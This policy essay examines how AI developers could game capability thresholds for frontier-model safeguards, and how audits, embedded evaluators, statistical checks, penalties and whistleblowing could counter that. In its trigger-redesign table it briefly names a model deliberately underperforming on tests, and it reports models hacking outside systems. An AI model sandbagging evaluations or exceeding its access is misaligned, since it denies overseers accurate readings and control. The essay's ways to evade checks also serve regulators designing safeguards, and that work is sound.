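On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave three federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers would voluntarily give the government early access to these models. Just Security, a legal publication, noted that the order created no compulsory licensing and cited no law that would have allowed it.

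The government soon controlled releases anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed them back on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the withdrawal as arbitrary, not based on any agreed threshold, and apparently prompted by a report from Amazon of a way around a model's safeguards. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)).

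The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for information (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026) and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

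Keeping a threshold secret can discourage gaming, but at least in a simple model, a published slope does so just as well, and outsiders can check whether the regulator is following it. Suppose developers know only that the threshold is somewhere between 40 and 60, with every value equally likely. Each point a developer hides then reduces the chance of a $200 million response by 5 percentage points, which is worth $10 million on average. The developer will therefore hide 2.5 points, just as it would under the slope, and scores will not bunch around a known threshold in a way that reveals the gaming.

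Keeping a threshold secret also only prevents gaming by companies that don't know it. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. It is not publicly known whether the version they read reveals the threshold. If it does, the companies with the most to gain can aim just below it, and the public can't check whether they have. Even a company that had never seen the threshold could estimate it by submitting several models and noticing which ones the government held back.

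If test questions were public, a developer could train on them, and a cyberattack exercise might help criminals. A regulator can keep current questions secret while publishing the threshold, the scoring method and the results, and release old questions once it stops using them. This would partly provide the verifiable evidence that the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for in place of "institutional faith".

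Discretion lets a government respond to dangers that no threshold covers. A way around a model's safeguards might not change its capability score, so a purely automatic trigger might have missed whatever problem Amazon reported. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell a justified intervention from a political one. Transformer makes this point about the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, given the company's poor relationship with the administration.

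Discretion also gives companies a reason to lobby officials instead of distorting a score. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a draft of the June order gave the government up to 90 days of early access. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allowed up to 30. That change might well have been sensible, but it shortened the possible delay for every covered model, and no company had to alter a test result to get it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". If that is right, developers have even more reason to stay on good terms with the officials who run it.

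### Redesigning one trigger

Imagine a simple rule for cyberattack capabilities. Before releasing a model, the developer runs a known test on it once. If the model scores 50 or more out of 100, the developer must first put $200 million worth of safeguards in place. A regulator could improve this rule in six steps, with invented numbers throughout:

1. **Split the response into four stages of $50 million each.** The stages begin at reported scores of 40, 45, 50 and 55. They add, in turn, closer monitoring of users, stronger protection of the model's weights, sales only to vetted customers, and a ban on release until outside experts have failed to break the safeguards. Typical developers will hide enough points to drop one stage, so in practice the stages apply from true scores of 45, 50, 55 and 60.

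2. **Use three indicators.** One is a cyberattack test with randomly chosen tasks. Another is an index of general capability, which developers want to be high because customers look at it. The third is the number of serious software flaws that the model found while the company's own staff were using it. The regulator converts each indicator into a stage and applies the middle one, which is the same as requiring two out of three. If only one indicator is high, the developer must repeat the tests within two weeks.

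3. **Count missing evidence against the developer.** A model that has had too few hours of expert testing moves up a stage.

4. **Make results expire.** They last three months, or until the developer gives the model new tools or further training. A higher result takes effect immediately, but a lower one must be repeated before the safeguards can be relaxed.

5. **Make it easier for officials to tighten the response than to relax it.** They can move a model up a stage at once if they publish their reasons within two weeks. To move it down, two agencies must agree and publish their reasons first, and the decision expires after 30 days.

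6. **Publish everything except the current test tasks.** The legislature must renew the rule every three years.

This version removes the $200 million cliff and makes a single bad test much less useful to a developer. It is also slower to run, more expensive and harder to explain. Several attacks would still work, at least in part:

| Attack | Why it is harder | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Developer lowers its scores | It has to distort two indicators, and each stage saves only $50 million | A developer with a *c* of $0.5 million could drop two or three stages on an indicator |
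| Model underperforms on tests | The rule also uses evidence from ordinary work | It may hide its abilities in the general tests too, which is enough to lower the middle stage |
| Rival provokes a false alarm | One high indicator leads only to more testing | Repeated tests could still delay a release |
| Developer delays or limits testing | Old results expire and missing tests count against it | It can fill the required hours with easy or repetitive tests |
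| Companies lobby officials | Officials must publish their reasons | Companies can lobby over where the stages begin, especially before each renewal |
| Developer never releases the model | The rule does nothing about this | The company can use a dangerous model internally without any of the safeguards |

It would be easy to write the rule so that it closes the last gap by applying as soon as staff start using a model. But to enforce it, the regulator would need to know that the model existed, and before release the company might be the only one that could tell the regulator.

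The same company would also supply the record of software flaws and control the outside testers' access to the model. If it falsified the record and restricted the testers, it could suppress two of the three indicators, and the middle stage would then be too low.

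## Auditors, data checks and penalties

A regulator that relies on a company's records can require an audit of them. But if the company hires the auditor, the auditor has a reason to find nothing wrong if they want to be hired again. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollutants, and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about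 40,000. Some auditors probably invented readings without measuring anything.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories. They picked about half of these at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
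- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely put a factory below the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, presumably because a very clean reading would have looked suspicious. The changes made false passes 80 percent less common, which also removed much of the bunching just below the limit. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

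Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes supported one another. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who faced repeat readings would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if factories did the hiring.

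### Evaluators inside AI companies

In August 2026, the outside evaluator METR began assessing Anthropic from inside the company. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it earns money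 by helping businesses adopt Claude.

Anthropic also gave METR employee-like access. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), METR sent six evaluators, and Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions. Anthropic can still remove evidence, as it did from the November assessment, though METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

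OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project and says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would learn nothing from this project about a dangerous model that OpenAI never released. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

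Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by a team of six. Under the project's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which looks to Mowshowitz like contract work.

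Assessors can't speak freely with most OpenAI staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on Apollo's pre-approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

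*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if the problem is a false reading on a trigger, the public could learn of it only after the model is in use.

### The White House Accord and the law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord asks companies for four layers of control: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee makes sure that problems get fixed.

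The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws. Amodei wants legislation to require both auditing and embedded evaluators.

The EU has stronger powers. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information.

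California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | What can be withheld from the public? | Who acts on the findings? |
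|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR took no fee for its November assessment | Non-public information | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled standard | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | OpenAI and a board committee |
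| White House Accord | The company | Left to the company | Left to the company | A board committee |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, for its own evaluations | The Commission | Trade secrets and other confidential information | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | The company, if it uses one | The company | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details | The Attorney General |

The company chooses its auditor under all these arrangements except the Commission's own evaluations. Nobody assigns auditors at random, pays them from a common pool, routinely repeats their work or rewards them for accuracy. An evaluator that refuses a fee may still feel pressure because it wants to be invited back.

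### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how far readers can trust an audit. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

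Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level of audit. According to the paper, neither of the top two levels is technically or organisationally feasible yet. An audit at today's level can therefore catch honest mistakes and careless lies, but a clean report does not prove that nobody manipulated a reading.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors' access include a model's internals, records of training and computing use, and interviews with staff. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants in the United States, which could withdraw their accreditation. This proposal comes closest to Gujarat's repeat readings.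 Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits, but the proposals would also expose those organisations to more scrutiny.

More access would not solve everything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that the discussion of auditing has got ahead of the science. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Two teams assessing an AI model could therefore disagree without either being dishonest, whereas teams in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment.

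### Statistical checks

False readings can also leave patterns in the data. To test for bunching, a statistician compares the number of readings just below a threshold with the number just above it. If nobody has adjusted anything, the two numbers should be about equal in a narrow enough band. If 60 of the 80 readings in this band are on the favourable side, chance would put at least that many there less than once in 100,000 times. With only 8 readings and 6 on the favourable side, chance would do so about one time in seven.

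The study of England's four-hour target used data on millions of hospital visits, but an AI regulator might see only four models near a threshold in a year. Even if all four fell on the favourable side, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 16. Combining several years of results would help only if the tests stayed the same, which they rarely do. Even a convincing result would not distinguish manipulation from avoidance.

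Comparing a reading with an independent measure works better when there are few readings. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, and its cloud provider's records show 10,000 chips running for 40 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second. The developer's figure would be right only if the chips averaged 26 percent of their peak. At 40 percent, the true count would be about 1.4 × 10^25. An auditor could then check the chips' logs to see how heavily they were used.

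For capability tests, a second team could repeat a sample of the developer's tests on the same version of the model. One lower score from the developer might be due to chance, but honest errors should go in both directions. If the developer's score was lower in nine of ten comparisons, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 percent.

A sudden change of method is another warning sign. The World Bank's *Doing Business* index ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Over about a decade, Chile's rank moved between 25th and 57th, tending to worsen under one president and improve under her political rival. In 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile and suggested that changes to the method might have been politically motivated. Researchers at the Center for Global Development found that most of the movement disappeared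 when they applied one method throughout. Romer soon withdrew the suggestion, and an outside review found no evidence of manipulation. A regulator could make such disputes easier to settle by requiring a company that changes its method to report results under both the old and new methods for a while.

Detailed logs would help most, because a single model produces thousands of test answers. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, guessing scores 25 on average. Guessing would produce a score of 10 or less fewer than once in 1,000 tries, so such a score would suggest that the model knew many of the answers and avoided them. A log of every test run, including abandoned ones, would also stop a developer from running a test ten times and reporting only the lowest score. The developer could still run tests that need little computing power on an unrecorded copy of the model, so an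 auditor would need to control the copy or compare the log with computing records.

### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will cheat if the gain is larger than the expected penalty. To deter it,

probability of detection × fine > gain from cheating.

With a 10 percent chance of detection, the fine must be more than ten times the gain to deter falsification. A developer that could save $200 million on safeguards by falsifying a score would need to face a fine of more than $2 billion.

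California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small to deter the developer. At a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty for one violation is $100,000, and the state would have to prove more than 2,000 violations to reach $2 billion. The EU's maximum fine for a company with revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, so the expected penalty at the same chance of detection would be $150 million. This would still not fully deter the developer, but in the falsification model it would reduce the largest profitable lie from 10 points to 5.

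These figures leave out lawsuits, lost customers and prison sentences, which can matter more than the fine. Volkswagen's total bill, for example, was many times its criminal penalty.

Very large fines also hurt honest developers when auditors make mistakes. If a regulator has a 2 percent chance of wrongly punishing an honest developer, a $2 billion fine costs that developer $40 million on average. Raising the chance of catching a cheat to 50 percent would let the regulator cut the fine to just over $400 million, which would reduce the honest developer's expected cost to about $8 million. Better detection is therefore usually preferable to a bigger fine, as long as audits are affordable and don't produce many more false accusations.

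Under Gujarat's old system, auditors could lose their licences for false reports, but such reports were common because nobody routinely checked the readings.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a false reading before any auditor does. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

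Staff also have good reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. An employee's shares in a company worth more than a trillion dollars can be worth far more than their salary.

SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and keep them informed about the investigation. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

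Protection from retaliation does not compensate a whistleblower for a damaged career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. California's AI law offers no such reward. Even if it offered 30 percent of its maximum penalty, that would be $300,000 per violation, less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

OpenAI's rules for its assessors make whistleblowing harder. An employee who isn't on the approved list can't tell Apollo about a false test result without the company finding out. An assessor with a confidential channel to all staff would be much more likely to hear about manipulation.

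### When someone puts pressure on the measurer

*Doing Business* also shows that the measuring organisation can come under pressure. Governments used the rankings to attract investors, and some set targets for improving their rank.

In 2017 a draft of the World Bank's next *Doing Business* report ranked China 85th, down from 78th. The Bank was then asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. According to a 2021 investigation by WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired, senior leaders and their aides pressed the *Doing Business* team about China's position. Staff reviewed the data and changed some of China's answers, which raised its score by about one point. The published report ranked China 78th.

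The investigators named Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, among those who applied pressure. She denied wrongdoing. By 2021 she led the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the case and kept her in office. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in a later edition. The Bank ended the index in September 2021.

China's rank improved without China needing to falsify its own records. An AI company or government could similarly influence an indicator's reading through whoever controls an evaluator's budget or access. Even government testing institutes, which don't depend on company fees, are exposed to this.

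The irregularities came to light because staff reported them internally in 2020, more than two years after the China edition appeared. Some told investigators they had not spoken up earlier because they feared retaliation. The Bank's replacement index, *Business Ready*, publishes its raw data and calculations so that outsiders can reproduce the scores. An AI evaluator could do the same with most of its results while keeping dangerous test questions secret.
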